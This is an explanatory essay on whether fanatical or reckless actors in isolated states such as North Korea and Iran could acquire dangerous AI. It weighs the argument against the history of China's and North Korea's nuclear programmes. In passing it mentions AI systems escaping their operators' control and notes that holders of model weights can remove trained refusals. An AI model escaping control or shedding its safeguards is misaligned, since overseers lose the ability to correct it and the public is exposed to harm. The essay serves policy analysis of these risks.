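# Fanatical or reckless actors in marginalised states and the risk that they acquire powerful AI

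## What the concern is and the terms it uses

Some researchers, executives and officials who work on artificial intelligence (AI) fear that a hostile, fanatical or careless leadership in an isolated state, or an armed movement operating from one, will obtain AI powerful enough to kill very large numbers of people. Their usual examples of such states are North Korea and Iran. The harms they have in mind are mostly engineered diseases, cyberattacks on power and water systems, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. The concern grew out of an older one about nuclear weapons, when people worried about who got the bomb as well as how many did.

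*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the concern at length. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI. They start with the rivalry between the United States and China, where they expect deterrence to work. Each side can spy on, corrupt or hack the other's AI projects or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres, so a government that tried to gain dominance would expect its rival to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works by influencing a government's intentions, since the government could still make the attempt but judges that it would lose by doing so.

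Rogue actors, by which they mean terrorist groups and "small pariah states", do not fit this picture. The three write that such actors are "less predictable", so other states have to limit what these actors can do, whatever their intentions. They think the standoff between the great powers also depends on these limits. It assumes rational players, so threats of sabotage lose their force once extremist regimes or factions hold large stocks of AI chips.

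Much of the concern depends on the claim that these actors are "less predictable", which the paper does little to support for states. Its discussion of terrorism focuses on Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and on attacks against infrastructure. It mentions North Korea mainly for its hackers, who have stolen billions. An unpredictable actor is also not necessarily impossible to deter. Deterrence can fail because an actor does not value what its enemies threaten to destroy, because its enemies cannot tell who struck, or because the actor misjudges the odds. Only the first of these requires a fanatic. Unlike a terrorist cell, a government in Pyongyang or Tehran has a capital, an army and its own hold on power to lose, so treating the two alike needs a separate justification. The paper's best argument for doing so is that AI-assisted attacks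 may be hard to trace, and a leadership that expects to stay anonymous may strike even if it is rational.

Schmidt put the fear more bluntly in a radio interview at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, reported in the BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'*. He named "North Korea, or Iran, or even Russia" as states that could adopt AI quickly enough to do real harm with it, and gave a biological attack as an example. He also described an "Osama Bin Laden" scenario, in which some "truly evil person" uses a part of modern life to harm innocent people. He supported American limits on exporting the most powerful chips but warned against over-regulating the industry. His examples share a hostility to the United States but are otherwise a loose group. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and can already kill on the scale he fears. Bin Laden led a network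 rather than a state, and it sheltered in Afghanistan under a Taliban government that few other governments recognised.

Others who share the concern put more weight on accidents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit whose staff think AI development on its present course is likely to cause human extinction. The paper defines misuse to include "malicious or incautious actors" and both deliberate and accidental harm. It also points out that AI that is harmless in itself may help its owner build better AI. As such AI spreads, more governments and groups can work at the frontier, a coordinated pause becomes harder to arrange, and someone is more likely to lose control of an AI. On this view, an isolated state could add to the danger without intending harm.

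According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, AI developers, in their own reports, and the British and American government institutes that assess AI risks now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical terror attack with AI help as a credible concern. This is a weaker claim than saying such an attack is likely, and it covers only terrorists, not states.

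### The argument in premises

None of these authors numbers the steps, but it takes five premises to get from their starting point to their conclusion.

1. Some leaderships in isolated states, or armed movements that operate from there, are fanatical or reckless. China's leaders at the time of their first atomic bomb, in 1964, had that reputation, and Aum Shinrikyo earned it.
2. Such actors will want powerful AI. The evidence is what North Korea, Iran and the Houthis (the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen) are doing with AI now.
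3. They can get it. North Korea's atomic bomb is the precedent for an isolated state that got what stronger states meant to deny it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the proceeds of cryptocurrency theft are the present-day tests.
4. Once they have it, they will use it to cause a catastrophe, or lose control of it and cause one by accident. Aum Shinrikyo shows how far the will to kill on a huge scale brings the ability with it.
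5. Other states could not stop them in time, whether by deterrence, sabotage or defence. China's bomb bears on whether threats can restrain leaders whom their enemies call fanatical, and North Korea's on whether outsiders can halt a programme they know about.

If all five premises hold, the remaining option is to keep the technology out of these actors' hands, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. They defend the fifth premise mainly by arguing that attack has the advantage over defence. A cure for an engineered pathogen takes far longer to develop than the pathogen takes to spread, and the operators of power grids and waterworks leave known software flaws open for years because they cannot take their systems offline to repair them. They want denying access to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, since they do not expect it to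 work for ever.

The argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, and there are two reasons to be suspicious of it. First, isolation increases the fear of what a state might do, but it also keeps out chips, money and engineers, so evidence for the first premise is often evidence against the third. Second, the meaning of "powerful AI" can change between premises. An isolated state may easily get AI good enough to steer a drone, but the catastrophe in the fourth premise requires far more capable AI, so showing that a state could do the first does not show that it could cause the second.

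### Marginalised states and "rogue" states

A marginalised state is one that sanctions or isolation have largely cut off from international trade, finance and research. The term describes a state's circumstances rather than its rulers' aims, so anyone can check whether it applies using trade figures and sanctions lists. Marginalisation is a matter of degree. North Korea is near the extreme, while Iran, also under heavy sanctions, has kept up much more trade and science.

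"Rogue state" is a political label used mainly by American governments. In 2000 it covered Libya, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Syria, Cuba and Iraq, according to the Mail & Guardian's *USA DROPS "ROGUE STATE" CLASSIFICATION* (2000). *Rogue States* (Bowen, 2000) lists only Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, so the membership was uncertain. In June 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright replaced the term with "states of concern". Her spokesman said that the category had "outlived its usefulness" but insisted that policy had not really changed, as *U.S. Drops Term 'Rogue State'* (Mufson, 2000) reported. Washington lifted some sanctions on North Korea the same day, according to Simeone (2000), which suggests that policy had changed. The journal *Disarmament Diplomacy* reported that an unnamed official gave a practical reason for dropping the term, which was that it did not help to call these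 governments rogues one minute and ask them to be reasonable the next.

Critics also complained that people used the term "rogue state" as a substitute for thinking. *CRITIQUE/ROGUE STATE TALK*, a University of Vermont collection of writing against the term, includes an extract that calls it a "lazy convenience" that made the countries concerned harder to understand. Another extract argues that grouping such different countries together pushed Washington towards a single policy of isolation for all of them. It adds that the label was easy to apply to new targets. In 1998, for example, a Republican critic applied it to China when demanding that the president cancel a visit.

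George W. Bush's administration revived the term while arguing for missile defence. In January 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio applied it to both North Korea and Iran, according to *Marco Rubio and the Outlook for North Korean Human Rights*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. In a statement carried by its state news agency, KCNA, North Korea replied that the United States, "the most depraved state in the world", had no business branding other countries (*Spokesman for DPRK Foreign Ministry Issues Press Statement*, 2025).

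The term "rogue state" is a problem here because it both describes a state's position and judges its rulers' aims, so a writer who starts with it has already assumed the argument's first premise. "Pariah state" is a little better, since it means only that others shun the country. Even people who agree about the danger use the terms differently. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, "rogue actors" include small pariah states, while Barnett and Scher use the term to include hostile states of any size.

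A state can be marginalised without being weak, and armed movements mostly need weak states. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite figures that place roughly nine in ten terrorist attacks, and 98 percent of terrorism deaths, in countries in conflict. A large weapons or AI programme instead needs a government that can collect taxes, guard facilities and enforce its orders. North Korea is isolated but not weak, so it could plausibly host a secret programme but would be a poor base for an independent militia.

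### Fanatical, reckless or neither

A fanatical actor has aims so absolute that it would accept enormous losses, including its own, to achieve them. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out the Tokyo attack to bring about the end of the world, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023).

A reckless actor takes large risks of causing a catastrophe without seeking one. The same overview describes a case from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. American warships dropped low-explosive depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact and carried a nuclear torpedo, which its captain and political officer agreed to fire. The flotilla commander, who happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it. Accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing. Neither government wanted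 a nuclear war, but both had created the conditions for one.

Neither example comes from a marginalised state. Aum Shinrikyo recruited and armed itself in a rich, open democracy, and the two navies belonged to the superpowers. A state can also be isolated without being fanatical. South Africa's apartheid government, under a United Nations arms embargo and widening trade sanctions, secretly built six atomic bombs and then dismantled them around 1990, which suggests that its aims were not absolute. Judging whether a leadership is fanatical or reckless therefore requires evidence about the leadership itself.

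There is some reason to expect armed movements with territory to be less extreme than cults. Kempkey and colleagues note that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, money and legitimacy, all of which they could lose by killing indiscriminately. This dependence does not restrain recklessness, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside think can be as dangerous as malice. In their example, if many research teams could publish an AI system with dangerous biological skills, the team least worried by the risk decides for everyone whether it is published.

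### What it takes to have an AI model

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, the model weights, which a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training finds those numbers by having the computer repeatedly make predictions about a vast body of text or images, check them against the right answers, and adjust the weights slightly. Running the model means using the finished weights.

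Training and running a model both need compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply, but in very different amounts. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a hundred days if none of them sat idle. A hundred such chips would need 27 years to do the same. A trained model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it, and running a model for a modest number of users takes a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it.

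Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, because the correlation between compute and a model's test scores is above 95 percent. The analogy holds for training a model but is much weaker for running one, because weights, unlike uranium, can be copied perfectly at almost no cost.

How much harm an actor could do depends on which of three levels of AI it has:

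- Task-specific AI does one job, such as recognising targets in drone video. It can make an army or a police force more effective, and it needs few chips.
- A dangerous general-purpose model can give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, along with thousands of innocent tasks.
- A leading model is at or near the best in the world at that date.

"Dangerous" refers to a fixed level of ability, whereas the level that counts as "leading" rises every time someone trains a better model. An actor that always trails the leaders will therefore still reach the dangerous level eventually, provided it keeps advancing. This makes the lag important, meaning the time between a capability's first appearance anywhere and a given actor's acquiring it. Defenders can use that time to prepare, so a lag of five years poses a quite different problem from a lag of six months.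 Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors that did not have it, and when it happens matters as well as whether it does.

### Four routes to it

A marginalised state or a movement inside one can build a model, rent access to someone else's, steal or copy one, or download one.

| Route | What the actor needs | What it gets | Who can get in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Many chips, electricity, data, skilled staff | Its own model, free of outside control | Chip makers and the states that license exports |
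| Rent | An account and a way to pay, often under a false name | Answers from a model on the owner's computers | The company that runs the model |
| Steal or copy | Hackers, an insider or a great many queries, and chips to run the result | A duplicate or an imitation | The developer's security staff |
| Download | An internet connection and chips to run the model | The full weights, for good | Nobody, once the weights are public |

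Renting access to a model requires little of the customer because the owner supplies the chips. A sanctioned programmer with a borrowed identity may be able to use a leading model within minutes. But the owner can also train the model to refuse some requests, filter its inputs and outputs, require proof of identity, and close the account. Someone who holds the model's weights can avoid all of these controls, including by removing the trained refusals.

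A model can be copied by distillation as well as by theft. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities, so an actor who only rents access to a model can collect enough of its answers to train an imitation of their own. The imitation usually falls short of the original, and training it still takes chips.

An open-weight model is one whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that publicly releasing a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because no one can recall a released model. They want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

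Their other proposals match the remaining routes fairly well. Export licences, inspections and chips that report their own location would hinder building, customer checks and refusals would hinder renting, and tighter security at AI companies would hinder theft. The proposed security standard is meant to keep out well-resourced terrorists and disloyal insiders, but not the most capable states, since they consider that implausible and ruinous to try. This leaves a gap because North Korea falls somewhere between these groups. It is clearly a pariah state, and they report that its hackers have stolen billions.

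### Rate, chance and severity

Risk analysts usually break a danger like this into three quantities and multiply them:

expected harm = rate of attempts × chance of success × severity

Kempkey and colleagues call this form standard and apply it to catastrophic terrorism. The rate is how often non-state actors attempt a catastrophic attack, the chance is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the severity is the harm if it does.

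Suppose a group attempts a mass poisoning once every five years, succeeds one time in twenty, and kills 1,000 people when it does. The expected harm is 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 10 deaths a year. No single year would have 10 deaths, because a century would bring, on average, nineteen failed attempts and one that kills 1,000 people. Now suppose an AI model makes the group bolder, so that it tries 0.3 times a year, and more competent, so that it succeeds one time in ten. The expected harm rises to 0.3 × 0.10 × 1,000, or 30 deaths a year. Uplift refers only to the change in competence, meaning how much more likely an attempt is to succeed with AI than without it, which in this case is twice as likely.

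That sum assumes the group has the model. If the group has a one-in-four chance of getting it, the expected figure is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30, or 15. Kempkey and colleagues state that all their conclusions are conditional on such actors gaining access to capable AI, and they do not try to forecast when that will happen. They think AI help with planning would then probably raise both the number of attempts and the chance of success. They are less sure about the effect on severity, because physical obstacles to carrying out an attack remain. They are judging only the direction of these effects, and they warn readers not to infer that the effects are large.

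The formula can be adapted to states and to accidents. For a reckless government, the rate becomes how often it uses a risky system, and the chance becomes the probability that the system goes badly wrong. Both versions have two weaknesses. First, the quantities are not independent. The most ambitious attacks are also the most likely to fail, so multiplying the success rate of crude attacks by the death toll of sophisticated ones gives too high a figure. Second, severity is close to guesswork for anything that spreads by itself. A contagious pathogen could turn the 1,000 in the example into a million, and analysts can't tell from past attacks how much weight to give that possibility.

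## China's atomic bomb in 1964

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. No earlier case comes closer to the present fear about AI. The United States did not recognise Mao Zedong's government and worked to keep it out of the United Nations. The Soviet Union had helped start the bomb programme, but the two countries fell out from 1959 and Moscow never handed over the sample bomb it had promised. The historian Francis Gavin calls Mao's China "far more 'rogue'" than Iraq, Iran or North Korea in *How Dangerous?* (2020). China had fought American troops in Korea, attacked India and threatened Taiwan, and upheaval at home had led to millions of deaths. Mao had told foreign communists that a war which killed half of humanity would not be so bad.

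### What Mao said about nuclear war

Mao Zedong spoke about nuclear war at a conference of communist parties in Moscow on 18 November 1957. He guessed that such a war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, which he called "very scary". He then said that losing half "would not be that bad", because the communists would not have wanted the war and the other side would have imposed it (Mao, 1957, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech at the Moscow Conference*). He had told the Indian leader Nehru that imperialism would vanish, the surviving half would live under socialism, and the population would recover within a century.

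The rest of the speech makes it hard to read this as literal fanaticism. Mao mainly asked for fifteen years of peace, in which he expected the Soviet economy to overtake America's and China's to overtake Britain's. He also pointed out that China had no atomic bomb, "just grenades". A leader without a bomb has good reason to appear unafraid of a nuclear-armed enemy, because the enemy's threats work only if he fears them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made much the same point to an American envoy in 1963, saying that whoever lacked nuclear weapons "shouted the loudest".

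Three months after the speech, Mao told the Soviet ambassador that it was "inconceivable" that anything could come of fighting an atomic war, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Conversation of Mao Zedong with Soviet Ambassador Pavel Yudin (Excerpt)* (1958). That is hard to reconcile with indifference to mass death, although Soviet bombs protected China and Mao may have wanted to sound sensible to the ambassador. The wording of the speech is also uncertain, because the unedited text is an English translation of a Russian record and Mao later edited a Chinese version himself. His words alone do not show whether he was a fanatic, so his conduct has to count for more.

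### The plans for a strike

President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s", one adviser recalled. In August 1963 he told reporters that by the 1970s China might pose the greatest threat to peace since the Second World War, according to a news agency report in Papers Past's *Kennedy Sees Chinese Threat*. The columnist Stewart Alsop wrote about "the madness of Mao Tse-tung" and said that destroying China's nuclear sites would be technically easy. Heisbourg writes in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be* that people assumed that if countries like "unpredictable Red China" had the bomb, someone would use it. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly call today's pariah states "less predictable".

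*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show that American planning to stop China's bomb went well beyond discussion. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, listed ways to force China into a nuclear test ban. These included sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air raids on the nuclear sites and a single tactical nuclear weapon. But the covering memo called overt force "unrealistic", because China might retaliate and might break any treaty it signed under duress. The chiefs thought Soviet consent would greatly improve the odds of success. Kennedy sought it that July, but Khrushchev would not discuss it and predicted that a bomb would make China "more restrained".

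Kennedy also considered using Taiwan, whose government still hoped to retake the mainland. In September 1963 its security chief, Chiang Ching-kuo, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to Baotou, deep in China's interior, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles two years earlier.

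Until then no civilian official had worked out in detail what a strike would achieve. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist in the State Department, did so in April 1964, after Lyndon Johnson had become president. He examined four methods:

- An American air attack would take too many sorties to destroy the targets completely.
- Taiwan could not mount an air attack alone, and Washington could not convincingly hide its help.
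- Agents inside China could attack on the ground, but there were none available.
- A team of 100 saboteurs dropped from Taiwan could do great damage to a site without destroying it.

He thought that even a successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He doubted that the danger justified such risks. In an earlier study he had argued that the United States could devastate China while China could not hit back, so Chinese leaders would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack. Even long-range missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry", according to a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017).

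Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, made the best case for attacking at a meeting in September 1964. Robert Komer of the White House staff recorded it in a memo that the State Department later published alongside McCone (1964), in *Memorandum for the Record*. Rowen conceded that China would not become dangerous overnight, but he told his colleagues to look fifteen years ahead. The Soviet Union had become a superpower within fifteen years of its first bomb test. He argued that China might have crude intercontinental missiles by 1979 and might share its technology more freely than Moscow or Washington did. He thought a limited non-nuclear raid could destroy the two main installations and delay China's program by two to five years.

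Robert Johnson replied that China was much further behind than the Soviet Union had been, and that countries such as Israel had their own reasons to want a bomb. Others worried that an attack on China's nuclear sites would set a precedent, and that Egypt might then feel free to attack Israel's. Walt Rostow, who ran the State Department's policy planning, did not accept that China would become bolder. "With nuclear weapons comes caution," he said, pointing out that the Soviet Union had pushed harder over Berlin before it had the bomb than after.

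At a meeting on 15 September, the president's senior advisers had already rejected an unprovoked, unilateral US attack. They left open a joint operation with Moscow, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. Lyndon Johnson was also running for re-election as the peace candidate and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. It is hard to tell how much the reassuring analysis mattered compared with these motives. Burr and Richelson do not know whether the president read the study of military action, though he received a short summary of Robert Johnson's conclusions.

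American intelligence was also wrong about the targets. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor they thought they had found at Baotou. There was no such reactor, and the bomb used enriched uranium, which a plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January 1964. Robert Johnson said that plant might be impossible to complete. Even a successful raid on Baotou alone could have left China's supply of bomb material intact.

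### What China did with the bomb

On the day of the test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make and nobody could verify it, so the size of China's arsenal is better evidence of its intentions. China built a few hundred warheads at most during the Cold War, while each superpower built tens of thousands, and it began expanding quickly only in the 2020s. A force that small could deter a superpower but not disarm one. However, poverty and limited technology also kept the arsenal small, so its size does not prove that China's aims were modest.

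Rowen forecast China's capabilities much more accurately than its intentions. China tested an intercontinental missile over its full range in 1980, only slightly later than he had feared, but by then it was in effect an American ally against the Soviet Union.

China still took some military risks after it got the bomb. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and fighting between the two nuclear powers continued at intervals into the summer. That August the Soviet government threatened China's nuclear sites, though Burr and Richelson leave open whether it meant to carry out the threat. China agreed to talks in September. Mao's behaviour was reckless but not suicidal, since he was willing to start a border fight with a far stronger nuclear power but not to let it grow into a war.

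### Waltz and Sagan on whether threats work

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz built a general theory on behaviour of this kind, most famously in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that rulers want to stay in power and that very few political aims are worth the destruction of their country. Even a small chance that a few enemy warheads will survive is enough to deter an attacker. In his view, deterrence does not require a kind or wise ruler, because a dictator who has survived rivals and plots is usually sensitive to threats against his own power. Waltz held this view for the rest of his life, and near the end of it he argued that an Iranian bomb would stabilise the Middle East.

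Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thought Waltz was wrong to focus on leaders. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate*, which the two published together in 1995, he argued that a sane ruler does not guarantee safety, because the armed forces handle the weapons and have their own routines and interests. Officers tend to favour striking first, and they may hide their mistakes or fail to protect their weapons. Complicated systems under time pressure also have accidents. These problems are worse where civilians have little control over the military, as in many of the states that might acquire a bomb.

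China's own record gives some support to Sagan's view. In October 1966, early in the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead across several hundred kilometres of its own territory and exploded it at the test site. The test succeeded, but a failure in flight could have dropped the warhead on Chinese citizens. The superpowers also had near misses that didn't involve a fanatic, as with the Soviet submarine in the Cuban crisis. The American deliberations of 1963 fit Sagan's theory less well. The Joint Chiefs warned against overt force that April, but in December, after finding that a conventional attack would need a great many sorties, they proposed studying a nuclear one.

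Waltz and Sagan can both be right, because they mostly explain different dangers. Waltz argues that deterrence keeps rulers with something to lose from attacking deliberately. His argument does not cover a group with no state to lose, such as Aum Shinrikyo, and deterrence does little to prevent accidents.

### How much one case can show

China's restraint is only weak evidence for Waltz. Suppose that leaders with Mao's reputation start a nuclear war either 1 percent or 25 percent of the time, and that the two rates initially seem equally likely. A peaceful outcome has a 99 percent chance under the first rate and a 75 percent chance under the second. One peaceful outcome therefore raises the probability of the lower rate from 50 percent to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.75), or about 57 percent. That leaves a 43 percent probability that the rate is 25 percent, which would be intolerable. Gavin, who thinks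 that governments have exaggerated the danger from rogue states, still warns that the absence of a war does not prove that deterrence prevented it. The two sides may not have wanted to fight.

It is also unclear whether the case shows that threats can restrain a fanatic, because Mao may not have been one. His wish for fifteen years of peace and the limits he set on the fighting in 1969 make it more likely that his enemies misjudged him. If they did, threats might still fail against an actual fanatic. China's bomb is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the label "fanatic" than evidence that fanatics can be deterred.

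Gavin offers a reason why the label might have been unreliable. In work with Mira Rapp-Hooper, he found that the United States had tried to stop even its allies from getting the bomb, because even a weak state with nuclear weapons can deter the United States from intervening. A 1961 State Department report raised this concern about China. Officials could have had good strategic reasons to fear a Chinese bomb without knowing much about Mao's state of mind. The same may be true of officials who now warn about AI in North Korea or Iran, and they could still be right about the danger.

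### A known attacker and a deliberate act

Threats of retaliation work best when the attacker expects to be identified and can choose whether to attack. Both conditions held fairly well for China. American aircraft collected debris from the 1964 test, and within four days scientists knew that the bomb had used uranium. Even so, US naval intelligence suggested in 1965 that China might disguise an attack by firing missiles from a submarine, so that Washington would blame the Soviet Union and strike it. But China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

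The first condition is much less secure with AI. A cyberattack can pass through computers in several countries, and doctors might mistake an engineered disease for a natural outbreak. Investigators may find the culprit months later through payments, intercepted messages or a defector, but deterrence depends on what the attacker expects beforehand. A marginalised state would at least be an early suspect, which should make its leaders careful. But a government that expects to be blamed for any attack could have less reason to hold back. Contagious disease also has a deterrent effect even if nobody identifies the source, because it could spread to the attacker's own population.

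The second condition fails altogether if the catastrophe is an accident, because threats cannot deter operators from losing control of an AI system by mistake. Threats might persuade a government to take more care in advance, but only if it believes that the risk is real, and AI developers disagree about how large it is. Mao, by contrast, knew that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. Sagan's worries therefore apply more readily to AI than Waltz's reassurance does. A ruler who badly wants to survive could still approve an unsafe system because his engineers, wanting to please him, had told him it was safe.

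Preventive attack is the obvious alternative when deterrence looks weak, and the 2026 attacks on AI facilities showed that it is a real possibility. Robert Johnson's objections apply to AI with some changes. A large data centre is easier to find than the Lanzhou plant's uranium was, but a copy of a model's weights can survive the destruction of the building where it was trained. The attack would then delay the other side only until it found more chips.

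## North Korea's atomic bomb and the record of proliferation forecasts

Thirty years after deciding against bombing China's nuclear plants, the United States considered bombing North Korea's and again held back. North Korea exploded its first atomic bomb on 9 October 2006. By then it had been through a famine and the collapse of its Soviet patron, and every major power, including China, opposed the test. This case gives the strongest support to the third premise of the argument about AI, that fanatical or reckless actors in marginalised states can acquire it. But North Korea took more than 25 years to get the bomb, and most of the other states that started trying after 1970 never succeeded.

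### Yongbyon, 1965 to 2006

The Soviet Union trained North Korean physicists and supplied a small research reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, which started up in 1965. Around 1979, North Korean engineers began building a larger reactor there themselves, modelled on Britain's earliest nuclear power stations, whose design the British had published. It ran on natural uranium, which North Korea mines, so no other country could cut off its fuel. The reactor started up in 1986 and generated five megawatts of electricity, which was of little use to the country. But it also produced plutonium in its uranium fuel, and the engineers were building a plant nearby to extract it.

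North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985 under Soviet pressure. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). North Korea had eighteen months to conclude an inspection agreement but took more than six years. Inspectors arrived in 1992 and found from samples that it had extracted plutonium several times, although it had declared doing so only once. They asked to see two sites where they suspected it had hidden the waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal from the treaty. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

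In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the 8,000 or so fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, which held enough plutonium for about five bombs. President Bill Clinton's officials prepared a plan to bomb the site. They thought the raid would succeed but feared it would start a war, and North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and came back with an offer to freeze the nuclear programme, which the two governments turned into the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea shut the reactor and the plutonium plant, stopped work on two much bigger reactors and let inspectors watch over the fuel rods. In return, an American-led consortium would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and, by about 2003, two modern power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

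The freeze lasted eight years. Its critics say that it paid North Korea to wait. Its defenders point to the two unfinished reactors, which could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year but decayed until they were worthless. The defenders have the better case on plutonium. However, the oil often came late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. North Korea had also secretly begun buying equipment to enrich uranium. American diplomats confronted it in October 2002 and believed that its officials had admitted this, which North Korea then denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it was leaving the NPT, the first member to do so. It then extracted the plutonium from the stored rods.

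In September 2005, after talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons. The talks then stalled over American action against a bank in Macau that held North Korean money, and North Korea tested a bomb thirteen months after the promise. It had told China to expect an explosion of four kilotons (4,000 tonnes of TNT), but the actual explosion was less than one kiloton. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions only after the test, so the sanctions that had failed to prevent it were mostly American.

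American satellites had watched Yongbyon since the early 1980s, but outsiders halted the plutonium work only while North Korea agreed to halt it in return for concessions. That supports the fifth premise, though the halt lasted eight years, which is a long delay in AI development.

### What A. Q. Khan sold

The uranium equipment came through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a firm that supplied a uranium enrichment company, and he took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving more of the lighter kind, uranium-235, near the centre. Thousands of machines working in series can raise the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 percent to the roughly 90 percent that a bomb needs. Khan ran Pakistan's enrichment plant, and from the late 1980s he sold the technology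 through middlemen in several countries to customers including Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that North Korea got nearly two dozen centrifuges. The network became public in 2003, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

North Korea's first bomb did not depend on Khan, because its plutonium came from Yongbyon. He gave the country a second route, uranium enrichment, which was easier to hide. A reactor gives off steam that is visible in satellite images, whereas a centrifuge hall looks much like any other factory. Outsiders learned how far the work had gone only in November 2010, when North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges.

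Libya bought from the same network. Hymans (2012) recounts in *Botching the Bomb* that it ordered everything in Khan's catalogue but could not make the parts work together. When inspectors arrived after Libya gave up its programme in 2003, they found much of the merchandise still in its packing crates.

### Who will try, and who will manage it

Analysts who try to identify the next North Korea look at supply and demand. Supply means the fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), the know-how and the industry. The material is usually the hardest part. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb, and making either takes a large plant. Demand means the reasons for wanting a bomb, such as a threatening neighbour, national prestige, or scientists and officials at home who gain from the project. *Why Do States Build*,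 an Air University study of India's bomb, treats these reasons as pressures that add up, and argues that a threatened state goes ahead once the domestic and moral pressures for a bomb outweigh those against it.

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, tested both sides together. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way assembled yearly data on more than 150 countries from 1945 to 2000 and divided the path to a bomb into three stages. A state explores when its leaders seriously consider the weapon, pursues when they commit to building it, and acquires when it has exploded or assembled one. The authors then fitted hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state enters a stage in a given year if it has not done so already. The usual form is

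hazard = baseline hazard × e<sup>(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)</sup>

Each *x* is a characteristic of the state, and each *b* is a number fitted to the historical record. Suppose that *x₁* is 1 for a state with a long-standing rival and 0 for any other. A fitted *b₁* of 0.7 would mean that having a rival roughly doubles the yearly chance, since e<sup>0.7</sup> is about 2. Singh and Way checked their results with a second method, which estimates the stage a state is in each year.

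In their results, proliferation was associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a great power's protection, and weak ties to the world economy. The last is close to the definition of a marginalised state. This correlation does not prove that isolation makes governments want the bomb, because a suspected bomb programme also brings sanctions, which isolate a state further. But a state with few trading partners has less to lose from sanctions, so the effect probably runs both ways.

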